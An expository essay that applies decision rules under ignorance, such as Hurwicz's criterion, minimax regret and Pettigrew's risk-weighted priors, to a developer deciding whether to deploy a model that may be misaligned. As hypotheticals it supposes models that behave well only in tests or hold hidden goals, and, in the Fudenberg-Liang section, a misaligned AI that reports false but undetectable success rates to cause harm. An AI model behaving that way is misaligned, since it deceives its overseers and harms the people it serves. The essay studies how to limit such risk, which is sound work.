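| Equal probabilities: average outcome | −400 | 10 | 0 | Restrict |
| Minimax regret: largest regret (lower is better) | 900 | 40 | 100 | Restrict |
| Hurwicz with α = 0.3 | −600 | −10 | 0 | Hold back |
| Hurwicz with α = 0.7 | −200 | 30 | 0 | Restrict |
| Hurwicz with α = 0.98 | 80 | 58 | 0 | Deploy fully |

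Luce and Raiffa show that following the majority of decision rules can leave a chooser with no best act. In their example, act A yields 2, 12 or −3 depending on the state, act B yields 5, 5 or −1, and act C yields 0, 10 or −2. They compare the acts by maximin, by equal probabilities and by Hurwicz's criterion with a weight of 0.25 on the best outcome. Two of the three rules rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A.

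### Why α resembles a credence

A developer who maximises expected utility would use the same thresholds, 0.4 and 0.956, for its credence p that the model is aligned. Both kinds of deployment have their best outcome if the model is aligned and their worst if it is not, while holding back gives 0 either way. The outcome that Hurwicz's criterion multiplies by α is therefore the one that expected utility multiplies by p, so the two formulas give the same number whenever α equals p.

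The match fails when an act has a better outcome if the model is misaligned than if it is aligned. Suppose the developer can hold the model back and spend 20 on defences against misaligned AI systems. If the model is aligned, the developer loses the 20. If the model is misaligned, other companies have probably trained similar ones, so the defences are worth 60, for a net gain of 40.

A developer who uses Hurwicz's criterion with α = 0.9 scores this preparation at 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 20 = 34, compared with 0 for simply holding back. A developer with a credence of 0.9 in alignment gives it an expected utility of 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × 40 = −14, which is worse than holding back. The results differ because Hurwicz's criterion puts the 0.9 weight on the preparation's best outcome, which occurs only if the model is misaligned. Both developers would still choose restricted deployment, which is worth 50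 by either calculation.

The same gap appears under extreme pessimism. At α = 0, the developer considers only the 20 it might waste by preparing, so it does not prepare. Someone certain that the model is misaligned would prepare, because doing so would bring a sure gain of 40.

A high α does not amount to believing that the model is aligned. Hurwicz's criterion gives the weight α to the state in which the act being evaluated has its best outcome. With α at 0.9, alignment gets 90% of the weight when the developer evaluates restricted deployment, but misalignment gets 90% when it evaluates the preparation. A credence in alignment would be the same for both acts.

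### Milnor's axioms

One can compare the rules by asking which general principles each respects, instead of testing them on one example after another. The mathematician John Milnor (1951) did this for four of them in *Games Against Nature*, which appeared in print in 1954. Luce and Raiffa set out his ten axioms, which the table below states in plain words. Maximax has no column because it is Hurwicz's criterion with α at 1.

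| Axiom | Equal probabilities | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering: the rule ranks all acts without going in circles | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Symmetry: the labels of acts and states do not matter | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Strong domination: an act that is better in every state ranks higher | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Continuity: a preference that holds as payoffs approach some values does not reverse when they reach them | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
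| Linearity: the unit and zero of the utility scale do not matter | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Row adjunction: a new act does not change the ranking of the old ones | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | **Breaks** |
| Column linearity: adding the same amount to every act's payoff in one state changes nothing | Keeps | **Breaks** | **Breaks** | Keeps |
| Column duplication: splitting a state into two identical ones changes nothing | **Breaks** | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
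| Convexity: if two acts tie, tossing a coin between them is no worse | Keeps | Keeps | **Breaks** if α is above 0 | Keeps |
| Special row adjunction: a new act that is never better than some old act does not change the ranking | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |

Milnor also proved that each rule is the only one that satisfies a particular subset of the axioms. No rule satisfies all ten, because such a rule would have to be the rule of equal probabilities, which violates column duplication. A developer choosing among the rules can ask which violation would do the least harm.

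If a developer assigns equal probabilities to the possible states, the recommendation depends on how the states are listed. Suppose someone divides misalignment into two kinds, say models with a hidden goal and models that have merely learned what tests look like. If the payoffs are the same for both, nothing practical has changed. But the rule now gives each of three states a probability of one third, so the expected payoff of restricted deployment falls from 10 to (60 − 40 − 40)/3, or about −7, and the developer holds back. A developer who listed 22 kinds of alignment and one kind of misalignment would deploy fully.

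Minimax regret has a different weakness, which is that adding an option the developer rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose an engineer proposes a more expensive defence programme with a payoff of −50 if the model is aligned and 70 if it is misaligned. Its largest regret is 150, so the developer would not choose it. But the proposal raises the best available payoff under misalignment from 0 to 70. The largest regret of restricted deployment therefore rises to 110, while that of holding back stays at 100, so the developer now holds back. The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this a very serious objection. He also doubted that differences in utility measure regret, since falling from 11 to 9 may not be equivalent to falling from 5 to 3.

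Payments that should make no difference can change what maximin and Hurwicz's criterion recommend. Suppose a public fund would compensate the developer with 100 if its model turned out to be misaligned, whatever the developer had done with it. Restricted deployment would then yield 60 in both states, while holding back would yield 0 or 100. A developer who follows maximin would switch from holding back to restricted deployment, because the worst outcome is now 60 for restricted deployment, 0 for holding back and −800 for unrestricted deployment. One who follows Hurwicz's criterion with α at 0.7 would switch from restricted deployment to holding back, which now scores 70 against 60. The payment raises the expected utility of every act by the same amount, so it doesn't change which act has the highest expected utility.

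One might defend the two rules by saying that the payment changes which state is worse, and that a cautious person is entitled to worry more about the worse state. Luce and Raiffa consider this defence and suspect that most people would drop it once they understood the axiom. That seems right for the developer, who would have to explain why a payment it will receive whatever it chooses should affect whether it releases a model.

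Violating convexity is less damaging. Take two acts that each yield 1 in a different one of three states and 0 in the others. With a weight of 3/4 on the best outcome, each scores 3/4. Tossing a fair coin between them gives an expected payoff of 1/2 in two states and 0 in the third, so it scores only 3/8, even though the coin will select one of the two acts anyway. Hurwicz could answer that an optimist enjoys looking forward to a splendid outcome and that the coin dilutes the prospect. Luce and Raiffa find this answer weak. But a developer could accept the violation, because it seldom needs to toss a coin between release plans.

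### Why only the best and worst outcomes count

The neglect of everything between the extremes looks like an arbitrary feature of Hurwicz's formula. It follows from plausible conditions. Hurwicz found an early version of the proof in 1951, and in 1972 Kenneth Arrow and Hurwicz, in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, used such conditions to characterise complete ignorance. In the simplified version in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism*, there are four:

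- the ranking of acts is consistent;
- an act that is at least as good in every state ranks at least as high, and one that is better in every state ranks higher;
- it does not matter which state has which payoff;
- merging two states that neither act distinguishes changes nothing.

The proof starts with two acts, (0, 0, 100) and (100, 100, 0), each written as a list of its payoffs in three states. Each act has the same payoff in the first two states, so the chooser may merge those states, which leaves (0, 100) and (100, 0). These tie because they differ only in order. For the same reason, (100, 100, 0) ties with (0, 100, 100). So (0, 0, 100) ties with (0, 100, 100). Any act (0, x, 100) with x between 0 and 100 is at least as good as the first of these and no better than the second, so it must tie with both.

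A rule that meets the four conditions therefore depends only on each act's best and worst outcomes. It could still combine them differently from Hurwicz's criterion, for instance by giving the best outcome less weight when the gap between them is large. A constant α requires more assumptions, chiefly that the unit and zero of the utility scale do not affect what the rule recommends.

The proof also reveals a problem with Hurwicz's criterion, which ranks (0, 100, 100) and (0, 0, 100) equally even though the first is better in one state and worse in none. Suppose a developer adds the possibility that its model is partly aligned, and considers two forms of restricted deployment. Both have a payoff of 60 if the model is aligned and −40 if it is misaligned. If it is partly aligned, the first plan has a payoff of 50 because staff can correct the model, and the second has a payoff of −30 because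 they cannot. Hurwicz's criterion ties the two plans at every value of α, although nobody should be indifferent between them.

Luce and Raiffa describe an easy repair, which is to discard such inferior acts before applying the criterion. This solves the developer's problem, but ties are then not transitive when acts are compared in pairs. The repaired rule ties (100, 0, 0) with (0, 100, 100), and (0, 100, 100) with (100, 100, 0), yet it prefers (100, 100, 0) to (100, 0, 0).

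Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves that no rule can combine five attractive properties: ranking acts transitively, keeping that ranking when new acts are added, treating two states alike when neither is more probable, keeping the ranking when a state is split, and always preferring an act that is better in some state and worse in none. Maximin, Hurwicz's criterion and minimax regret all lack the last property, and minimax regret's ranking can also change when new acts are added.

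Gustafsson uses the theorem to defend the rule of assigning equal probabilities to states. People usually reject this rule because its recommendations depend on how they list the states, but he concludes that every plausible rule must share that dependence. He suggests counting two states as distinct only if some possible act would have different outcomes in them. On this proposal, hidden goals and a learned sensitivity to tests would be different states if some safeguard worked against only one of them. He admits that the proposal would probably multiply the states enormously, so it gives a developer little help in practice. Schwarz treats the theorem as a step towards a harsher conclusion, that all rules for choosing under ignorance may be bad.

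### Remote possibilities and abandoned plans

Hurwicz's criterion can treat very different safeguards alike. In another example adapted from Luce and Raiffa, a developer has listed 100 ways its model might fail. One safeguard works against 99 of them, and another works only against the remaining one. A safeguard scores 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. Both have a best outcome of 1 and a worst of 0, so they tie.

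Most people would choose the safeguard that covers 99 failures. Hurwicz's defenders can reply that this choice assumes the true failure is more likely to be among the 99, and that someone in complete ignorance has no basis for assuming that. The 99 could also be described as a single kind of failure. The reply is consistent, but it also suggests that complete ignorance is rare. An engineer who had studied how models fail would usually have some reason to think the broader safeguard more likely to work.

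The criterion ignores how many states there are, but it is very sensitive to which extremes are listed. Suppose someone adds a state in which the model is aligned and so capable that full deployment would yield 10,000, while restricted deployment would still yield 60 and holding back 0. Full deployment now scores 10,000α − 900(1 − α) and is the best act at any α above about 0.083, compared with 0.956 before. If the developer gave this state a probability of one in ten thousand, it would add only about 1 to the expected utility of full deployment. Hurwicz's criterion doesn't use probabilities, so the developer has to decide beforehand which possibilities are too far-fetched to list. An extremely bad possibility would distort the scores in the opposite direction.

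Hurwicz's criterion can also lead a developer to make a plan and then abandon it when things go well. Suppose α is 0.3 and an audit is about to begin. If the audit finds misalignment, the developer must scrap the model, for a loss of 60. If the model passes, it may be aligned, or it may be misaligned in a way the audit missed. The developer can then restrict deployment or hold back.

| Plan | Aligned | Misaligned, audit misses it | Misaligned, audit finds it | Score before audit | Score after a pass |
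|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict deployment after a pass | 60 | −40 | −60 | −24 | −10 |
| Hold back after a pass | 0 | 0 | −60 | −42 | 0 |

Before the audit, the developer prefers the plan to release the model in restricted form if it passes. Once the model has passed, the developer becomes more cautious and prefers to hold it back. The loss of 60 was the worst outcome of both plans, so the possible loss of 40 did not count against releasing the model. A pass rules out the loss of 60, which makes the loss of 40 the worst outcome of releasing it.

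Expected utility does not produce this reversal, because the loss of 60 lowers the value of both plans equally. A developer who uses Hurwicz's criterion could avoid it by choosing a complete plan in advance and keeping to it. This may require a binding commitment, and a developer who foresaw its change of mind would accept a loss of up to 18 to make one, the difference between −24 and −42. But a commitment to release a model after a pass is dangerous if something else alarming turns up in the meantime. The developer would need to foresee which discoveries should cancel the commitment.

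### What could fix α?

The most literal reading of α is that it measures temperament. Luce and Raiffa call it the "pessimism-optimism index" and add, perhaps jokingly, that Hurwicz started with maximin and devised the index for people who found maximin too gloomy. If α is only a matter of temperament, two companies with identical models, tests and payoffs could set it at 0.3 and 0.7, and one would hold back while the other released its model. Neither could point to anything about the model that justified the difference.

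A person's choices can reveal their α, or optimism weight. Luce and Raiffa offer the chooser an act that pays 0 in one state and 1 in the other, and ask what guaranteed payoff would be just as good. Hurwicz's criterion gives this act a score of α, so someone who answers 3/8 has an α of 3/8 and can use it in more complicated problems. A developer who is indifferent between full deployment and a certain loss of 100 has an α of 0.8, since 1000 × 0.8 − 900 = −100.

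This method assumes that the developer uses Hurwicz's criterion. If it maximises expected utility instead, the same answer implies a credence of 0.8. An outsider who sees only that a company has chosen restricted deployment can infer that either its α or its credence lies between 0.4 and about 0.956. The preparation described above could distinguish the two explanations. If the only options were preparing and simply holding back, a developer with an α of 0.9 would prepare, while one with a credence of 0.9 would hold back. A company that has always been reckless would find that its α is high, but even a perfect measurement would show only how a developer chooses, not how it should choose.

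The remaining reading is ethical. On this view α expresses how far someone may let a hoped-for benefit count against a possible harm, which depends on who receives the benefit and who suffers the harm. A founder risking her own savings might reasonably use 0.9. She would need a much better argument to use 0.9 when the possible loss falls on people who have not agreed to the risk, and with a weight of 0.1 she would hold the model back. This reading is the most promising for a developer because it lets people debate the weight on grounds other than the founder's mood. The axioms don't help settle that debate, since they only show how to apply an optimism weight consistently once somebody has justified it.

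### Should the developer form a credence anyway?

Bayesians, who think that a rational person handles uncertainty with probabilities, would say that the developer should work out its credence in alignment and maximise expected utility instead of using these rules. Savage became the best-known defender of this view, despite having proposed minimax regret. Luce and Raiffa describe how his method might work. The developer would choose between a prize it gets if its model is aligned and the same prize with a known probability, and that probability would be adjusted until the developer did not care which offer it got. If that happened at 0.8, its credence in alignment would be 0.8. If its answers to several such questions conflicted, it should reconsider them until they were consistent.

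A theorem that Luce and Raiffa present, following Chernoff's work, supports the Bayesians. Anyone who accepts seven of the axioms they discuss, none of which refers to ignorance, must choose acts that are best for some assignment of probabilities to the states. The theorem does not determine which assignment. If the chooser also requires that relabeling the states make no difference, the probabilities must be equal, and the choice again depends on the list of states.

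Critics say that if a person could forget her answers and go through the questions again, she might well end up with different probabilities. A developer who arrived at 0.94 on Monday and 0.97 on Tuesday would restrict deployment on Monday and deploy fully on Tuesday. Dominitz and Manski similarly criticize researchers who fill gaps in their data by assuming a probability distribution, because those researchers commonly have little credible basis for choosing one. Savage himself did not recommend his theory for every problem. The economist Ken Binmore recalls that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside a "small world", though Savage never said exactly how simple a world had to be.

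A person's knowledge can fall between a single credence and complete ignorance. Hurwicz suggested in 1951 that she might be able to rule out some probability distributions but not to choose among the rest. She could then apply his weights to the best and worst expected utilities that the remaining distributions allow. The economists Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci developed a modern version of this approach in 2004. Binmore discusses a related form, which averages the lowest and highest probabilities an event could have.

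Suppose a developer thinks that any credence in alignment from 0.5 to 0.97 is defensible. Restricted deployment then has an expected utility between 10 and 57, full deployment has one between −400 and 70, and holding back still gives 0. Restricted deployment beats holding back at every α, even for a complete pessimist, because its lowest expected utility is 10. Full deployment wins only if α is above about 0.969. A little information about probabilities therefore rules out holding back, which the original criterion recommended at any α below 0.4.

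Luce and Raiffa see merit in the suggestion but ask how to decide which distributions to keep. Some distributions may also be more reasonable than others. If the chooser expresses this by assigning probabilities to the distributions, she may be just as unsure of those probabilities and face the same problem again.

The statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed a compromise that lets a chooser use her best guess without trusting it completely. She limits the regret she is willing to risk, then picks the act with the highest expected utility within that limit. A developer whose best guess is a credence of 0.97 would ordinarily deploy fully, for an expected utility of 70. If it refuses to risk a regret above 100, it has to rule out full deployment, whose regret could reach 900, and restrict deployment instead, for an expected utility of 57. Someone still has to choose the limit,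 but a company's board could set, publish and defend one more easily than a credence of exactly 0.97.

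## Can Hurwicz's criterion justify a belief?

A developer that wants to maximise expected utility needs a starting credence, and test results that fit both hypotheses equally well cannot supply one. In *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, Pettigrew (2021; published 2022) proposes choosing this credence with a version of Hurwicz's criterion. He treats each possible credence as an act and its accuracy as the payoff. If the proposal works, a developer's attitude to risk could make it rational to lean one way without any evidence. The proposal would also make precise William James's idea that people may differ in how they weigh gaining truth against avoiding error.

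### Accuracy as a payoff

A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the claim is true, or to 0 if the claim is false. A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared error. For a credence c that a model is aligned, the error is (1 − c)² if the model is aligned and c² if it is not. A credence of 0.8 therefore has an error of 0.04 if the model is aligned and 0.64 if it is not.

Squaring matters because, under plain distance from the truth, an exaggerated credence can have a lower expected error than an accurate one. Suppose the evidence makes it 80% probable that a model is aligned. Measured by plain distance, a credence of 0.8 has an expected error of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, while certainty that the model is aligned has an expected error of 0.2. With squared error the figures are 0.16 and 0.2, and 0.8 has a lower expected error than any other credence. A measure is "strictly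 proper" if, whatever the probability, the credence that matches it has better expected accuracy than any other.

This property rules out the most obvious way of bringing risk into the choice. Kelly's argument for permissivism relies on people differing in how much they mind error, but Sophie Horowitz pointed out that it works only for outright belief, not for credences. If the evidence gives a claim a probability of 0.8, a credence of 0.8 has the best expected score on every strictly proper measure, however that measure scores truth and error.

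A person's attitude to risk can enter a decision through her utilities or through her decision rule, as *Epistemic risk and permissive rationality (part I)* (2020) illustrates with a bet. Someone with £40 can pay £30 for a coin toss that returns £100 or nothing. She might refuse because each extra pound is worth less to her than the last. Even if she values every pound equally, she might refuse because she follows maximin. Pettigrew puts attitudes to risk about accuracy in the decision rule. He thinks a person choosing her first credences needs a rule that doesn't use probabilities, because she has none yet.

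His rule generalises Hurwicz's. It gives one weight to an option's best outcome, another to its second best, and so on down to the worst, with the weights adding up to 1. Hurwicz's criterion has the defect of ignoring the middle outcomes, and this rule fixes that if every weight is positive. The two rules are the same when there are only two states.

### Which credences the rule permits

Let λ be the weight on the more accurate case. (It is separate from α, which weighs the payoffs of acts.) If c is at least 0.5, the credence is more accurate when the model is aligned, so the weighted error is:

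λ(1 − c)² + (1 − λ)c²

Multiplying this out gives c² − 2λc + λ, which equals (c − λ)² + λ(1 − λ). The second term does not depend on c, so the error is smallest when c is as close to λ as possible. If λ is above 0.5, the best credence in this range is λ. If λ is 0.5 or less, the best credence is 0.5, the lowest in the range.

Credences below 0.5 are more accurate when the model is misaligned. The same calculation applies with the two states exchanged, and the best credence in alignment is then 1 − λ, or again 0.5 if λ is 0.5 or less. With λ at 0.7, the results are:

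| Credence in alignment | Error if aligned | Error if misaligned | Weighted error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 tie for best. A developer with this attitude may hold either, but both 0.5 and certainty would give it a higher weighted error. A cautious developer, such as one with λ at 0.3, has to stay at 0.5. Moving to 0.7 would raise its weighted error from 0.25 to 0.37, because it puts most weight on the case in which it is wrong.

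The answer does not depend on squared error. *Taking risks and picking priors* (2020), an earlier post by Pettigrew, reports that every strictly proper measure gives the same credences in the three-state case if a person's total accuracy is the sum of the accuracy of her individual credences.

On this view, almost any starting credence can be rational for somebody. A person who starts at 0.97 needs a λ of 0.97. Pettigrew suggests judging such weights by the practical choices that would go with them. Someone who used 0.97 for payoffs would give up a guaranteed 96 for an act that yields 100 in one of two states and nothing in the other, without knowing which state holds. Pettigrew suspects that some attitudes are too extreme to be rational but knows of no argument that establishes where the limit lies. He favours requiring every weight to be positive, though, which rules out starting with a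 credence of 0 or 1. Even a very bold developer therefore could not start out certain that its model is aligned.

### Why the rule favours neither hypothesis

Hurwicz thought his weight measured optimism. Pettigrew prefers to read it as an attitude to risk, since optimism sounds like an opinion about how the world is. The tie between 0.7 and 0.3 supports Pettigrew's reading. A developer with λ at 0.7 is hopeful about being accurate, and it would be equally accurate if it leaned towards alignment and the model was aligned, or leaned towards misalignment and the model was misaligned. Its hopefulness is therefore no reason to think the model is aligned rather than misaligned.

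The two permitted credences can still lead to different acts. In the running example, a developer with a credence of 0.7 restricts deployment, for an expected utility of 30, while one with a credence of 0.3 holds back, because restricted deployment would have an expected utility of −10. Boldness does not remove this difficulty, because full deployment requires a credence above about 0.956, and any λ that permits such a credence also permits one below 0.044, at which the developer should hold back.

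Hurwicz's criterion could choose between acts because deployment has its best outcome if the model is aligned. Accuracy has no such asymmetry.

A developer could introduce one by counting errors about dangerous models more heavily, for example by multiplying its squared error by 9 if the model is misaligned, but the measure would then no longer be strictly proper. If the evidence made alignment 80% probable, the credence with the lowest expected error would be 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 9), or about 0.31. The developer would have to adopt a credence lower than its evidence supports because of the harm a mistake could do. This is unnecessary because the developer already accounts for that harm by including the loss of 900 when it decides whether to release the model.

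The reason for preferring 0.7 to 0.3 must therefore come from elsewhere. It could be evidence, such as knowledge of what the training rewarded, or grounds for thinking one hypothesis more probable before any tests. It could also be practical in principle, but the practical case for believing that a finished model is aligned is weak.

### Choosing a credence and keeping it

One objection is that people do not choose their credences. Pettigrew agrees, and says he does not mean his description of the choice literally. He claims that a rational person has the credences it would be rational for her to pick if she could pick them and cared only about their epistemic value. A team that finds itself with a credence of 0.7 can therefore be rational without having deliberated, but by the same standard a team that finds itself at 0.3 is equally rational.

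If credences of 0.3 and 0.7 are both permitted, a developer could apparently switch between them at will, perhaps moving from 0.3 to 0.7 as the launch date approached. Pettigrew replies that a person who has adopted a credence uses it to judge everything else, including other credences. Judged from a credence of 0.3, the expected squared error is 0.21 for staying at 0.3 and 0.37 for moving to 0.7, so the switch looks like a mistake to anyone who still relies on 0.3. A person could switch without that inconsistency only by abandoning the basis of her judgements altogether, which he thinks people seldom do outside a crisis.

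Clifford's shipowner is a test case for this reply. Pettigrew asks whether the owner kept his original outlook and ignored some of his evidence, or adopted a new outlook and applied it to all the evidence. Pettigrew's theory rules out the first and could permit the second. But he also notes that the owner had no sudden conversion and worked deliberately to change his own mind for profit. A developer that reached 0.7 in this way could not defend itself by pointing out that 0.7 was a permitted credence. Even if the credence were rational, the way the developer reached it would give the people exposed to the model no reason to trust that credence.

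The rule also has to cover all of a person's credences at once. Suppose λ is 0.7 and a company asks one team for a credence in alignment and another for a credence in misalignment. Each team may answer 0.3. The two credences then add up to only 0.6, although one of the hypotheses must be true. Choosing both credences together avoids this, because the rule then permits only 0.7 for one and 0.3 for the other.

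Repeated practical choices cause similar trouble. Suppose one risky act is worth 0 if the model is aligned and 8 if it is not, a second is worth 8 if the model is aligned and 0 if it is not, and a safe act is worth 3 in both cases. A cautious person who puts a weight of 0.3 on the best outcome scores each risky act at 2.4. If she chooses between the safe act and each risky one separately, she takes the safe act twice and gets 6 in total. Taking both risky acts would have given her 8 whether or not the model is aligned. Pettigrew concludes that people should use his rule only once, to set their first credences, and maximise expected utility after that.

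Horowitz asked why risk should matter when choosing starting credences but not in later choices. Pettigrew answers that the starting credences already reflect the person's attitude to risk, so a second risk-sensitive rule would count it twice. This is persuasive if the person has a single attitude to risk, but a developer might be relaxed about being wrong and very anxious about hurting people. Caution about accuracy and caution about acts can also lead to different choices. A developer that is as cautious as possible about accuracy starts with a credence of 0.5, and maximizing expected utility then leads it to restrict deployment, for an average gain of 10. A developer that applies the same caution directly to its acts follows maximin and holds back.

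### Should attitudes to risk affect credences at all?

A more basic objection is that a credence should match the evidence, not the believer's temperament. Schwarz observes that if the total evidence gives a claim a definite probability, it is hard to see how any other credence could be rational. Pettigrew's proposal therefore has to do without such probabilities, and Schwarz complains that Pettigrew drops them without comment. Pettigrew does argue that anyone who believes there is one correct response to every body of evidence should say what it is, and that nobody has managed to do so, despite attempts by John Maynard Keynes, Rudolf Carnap and others.

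Nobody has produced it for a developer whose tests fit both hypotheses equally well. But few developers are completely ignorant, since they know how they trained the model and how earlier models turned out. Pettigrew's rule is for people who have no evidence on the question, or none they are willing to use. A developer with relevant evidence would have to set it aside, use Pettigrew's rule to choose a starting credence, and then update on the evidence by Bayes' rule.

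In *An alternative model of permissivism about epistemic risk*, Schwarz also denies that a rational person would treat all possibilities alike before seeing any evidence. Schwarz says that, without unusual evidence, such a person should be confident that observed patterns continue where nobody has looked and that witnesses tell the truth. Pettigrew's rule cannot require this, because if it permits high credence in an ordinary possibility and low credence in a sceptical one, it also permits the reverse.

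Schwarz's principle might provide a reason to lean towards alignment, which Hurwicz's criterion does not. The hypothesis that a model behaves well only in tests resembles a sceptical scenario, because it implies that the observed pattern stops where observation stops. Someone who accepts the principle therefore has some reason to start with a credence in alignment above 0.5. The principle's exception for unusual evidence weakens that reason, because if a model often recognises tests, its developer has a specific reason to expect different behaviour outside them. Schwarz also thinks that our norms do not fix exactly how low the credence in a sceptical scenario should be, and he suggests starting from a range of reasonable probabilities. If the range for alignment ran from 0.6 to 0.9, a developer could have good reason to lean towards alignment, but that reason would come from whatever justified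 the range rather than from Hurwicz's criterion.

### How the list of states changes the answer

Splitting one state into two can turn a single recommendation into a choice among several. With n states, Hurwicz's original criterion recommends equal credences if λ is no more than 1/n. If λ is higher, it recommends giving any one state a credence of λ and dividing the rest equally among the others.

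A developer with λ at 0.45 that lists only alignment and misalignment must start with a credence of 0.5 in each, and it chooses restricted deployment. If it then splits misalignment into models with a hidden goal and models that have merely learned what tests look like, the threshold falls to one third, which is below λ. The developer must now give one state 0.45 and the other two 0.275 each. Restricted deployment is worth 5 if alignment gets 0.45, but −12.5 if alignment gets 0.275, in which case the developer should hold back.

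The generalised criterion has the same dependence. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a developer may assign them to the three states in any order, so its credence in alignment may be 0.5, 0.3 or 0.2.

Pettigrew knowingly accepts the dependence. No rule can have all the properties he finds attractive, so he keeps two of them: the rule treats every state alike, and it prefers an option that is sometimes better and never worse. He gives up the requirement that splitting a state should change nothing. He argues that an option with three different cases has a second-best outcome, which a person may care about, while an option with two cases has none. That explains why a person might respond differently to a list of two states and a list of three, but it does not settle which list a developer should use. Pettigrew once argued for dividing credence equally over the finest list of possibilities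 a person can conceive of, but he has since rejected that argument.

### Does later evidence correct the starting credence?

An arbitrary starting credence would matter little if evidence soon outweighed it, but some starting credences prevent this even when the evidence is good. In an example from Pettigrew, an urn contains either three green balls and one purple or one green and three purple. A person will draw a ball, replace it and draw again. Before drawing, a cautious person following his rule gives each of the eight combinations of urn, first draw and second draw a credence of one eighth. If her first ball is green, her credence in the mostly green urn should rise, but it stays at one half, because under her equal credences a green ball is just as likely to come from either urn.

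The obvious remedy is to use the known proportions. If she expects green three quarters of the time from the first urn and one quarter from the second, and starts at one half for each, a green ball raises her credence in the first urn to 0.75. But Pettigrew's original rule permits these credences only if she puts at least 9/16 of the weight on the best two of the eight cases, which is a fairly bold weighting. He offers an amended rule that applies the weights to the expected accuracy under each possible urn, which lets a cautious person learn normally. He does not insist on the amendment, and accepts that a person who refuses to learn this way may be rational. A developer has good reason to insist on it, because the original rule would make even an informative test worthless to a cautious developer.

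With that settled, suppose two developers have the same λ of 0.7 and start at 0.7 and 0.3. They see a series of independent results, each three times as likely if the model is aligned as if it is not:

| Results seen | Credence of the first developer | Its best act | Credence of the second developer | Its best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | Restrict | 0.300 | Hold back |
| 1 | 0.875 | Restrict | 0.563 | Restrict |
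| 2 | 0.955 | Restrict | 0.794 | Restrict |
| 3 | 0.984 | Deploy fully | 0.920 | Restrict |
| 4 | 0.995 | Deploy fully | 0.972 | Deploy fully |

The first developer's odds that the model is aligned stay about 5.4 times the second's throughout, but after four results they agree about whether to release it. If each result were equally likely under both hypotheses, every row would repeat the first, and the developers would never agree.

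## What do formal models of the developer's choice recommend?

A developer that cannot defend a starting credence that an AI system is aligned can still limit what the system could do if it is misaligned. The running example gives restricted deployment a payoff of 60 or −40 without specifying these limits. Several recent formal models by economists and philosophers cover such limits, or the tasks and effort a developer should commit before it knows whether a system is aligned.

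### Delegating to a friend or an enemy

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study a designer who lets an AI system decide who receives a risky medical treatment. Treating someone is worth 1 if the treatment helps them and −1 if it harms them, and leaving someone untreated is worth 0. The designer can sort people into groups, for instance by age, and knows what share of each group the treatment would help, but not which members. Scans or genetic markers might identify those members, but only the AI knows how this extra information relates to the treatment's success.

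In this model, the AI is either aligned and maximises the designer's payoff, or misaligned and minimises it. The designer cannot tell which, so she sets two kinds of limit in advance. A treatment rate fixes the share of each group that the AI must treat, and she can check it afterwards by counting. An information limit restricts how much the AI's inputs can reveal about who will benefit from treatment, for example by withholding some inputs and blurring others.

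The designer judges each set of limits by two payoffs. In the best case, the AI is aligned and its inputs are as helpful as the limits allow. In the worst case, the AI is misaligned and the inputs help it do as much harm as the limits allow. She then combines the two payoffs using Hurwicz's criterion. Fudenberg and Liang give the worst case weight η, so η is 1 − α, where α is the optimism weight used earlier.

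Suppose the treatment helps 30% of a group and the designer leaves the inputs unrestricted. If she ignores the AI, she should treat nobody and get 0, because treating everybody would yield 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If she lets the AI pick 30% of the group to treat, an aligned AI picks exactly the people the treatment helps, which yields 0.3, while a misaligned AI picks only people the treatment harms, which yields −0.3. Weighting these payoffs by 1 − η and η gives a score of 0.3(1 − η) − 0.3η = 0.3(1 − 2η), which is above 0 only if η is below one half.

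The fixed rate limits her possible loss, because without it a misaligned AI could treat all of the 70% whom the treatment harms. The worst payoff would then be −0.7, and she should use the AI only if η were below 0.3.

In an earlier version, Fudenberg and Liang's *Friend or Foe* (2025), the AI reported how an input related to success, and the designer treated everyone who then seemed more likely than not to benefit, instead of a fixed share of people. Suppose the treatment helps 40% of people, and an input splits the population into parts of 60% and 40%. A misaligned AI can report a success rate of two thirds in the larger part and zero in the smaller. These rates average to the known 40%, so the designer cannot detect the lie. She treats the larger part, which may contain nobody whom the treatment helps, and her payoff is then −0.6. If she had fixed the treatment rate at 40%, she could have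 lost at most 0.4. The 2026 version proves that she never does worse by fixing the treatment rates and letting the AI choose whom to treat.

The best case requires informative inputs as well as an aligned AI, so η should not be read as simply the designer's credence that the AI is misaligned. If the inputs were useless, even an aligned AI would have to fill its quota at random, and treating a random 30% of the group yields 0.3 × (0.3 − 0.7) = −0.12. A designer with a credence of 0.6 in alignment might therefore be right to ignore the AI, even though the criterion recommends using it at an η of 0.4.

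### Why a smaller release is not a safer bet

The risk-reward frontier consists of the pairs of best-case and worst-case payoffs where the designer cannot raise one without lowering the other. For the 30% group with unrestricted inputs, it is a straight line. At one end she ignores the AI and gets 0 in both cases, and at the other she lets it treat 30% and gets 0.3 or −0.3. Lower treatment rates fall between these ends, and the possible loss always equals the possible gain. For example, a rate of 15% yields 0.15 or −0.15.

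The same reasoning applies to the running example. Suppose a developer releases its model with full permissions to a tenth of its users, and that gains and losses shrink in proportion. The payoffs are then 10 and −90, which beats holding back only if α is above 0.9. This is the same threshold as for full deployment, because releasing the model to fewer people reduces the possible gain and loss without changing the ratio between them. Restricted deployment has a much better ratio, with payoffs of 60 and −40, but a developer can get it only by also changing what the model can do, for instance by narrowing its permissions.

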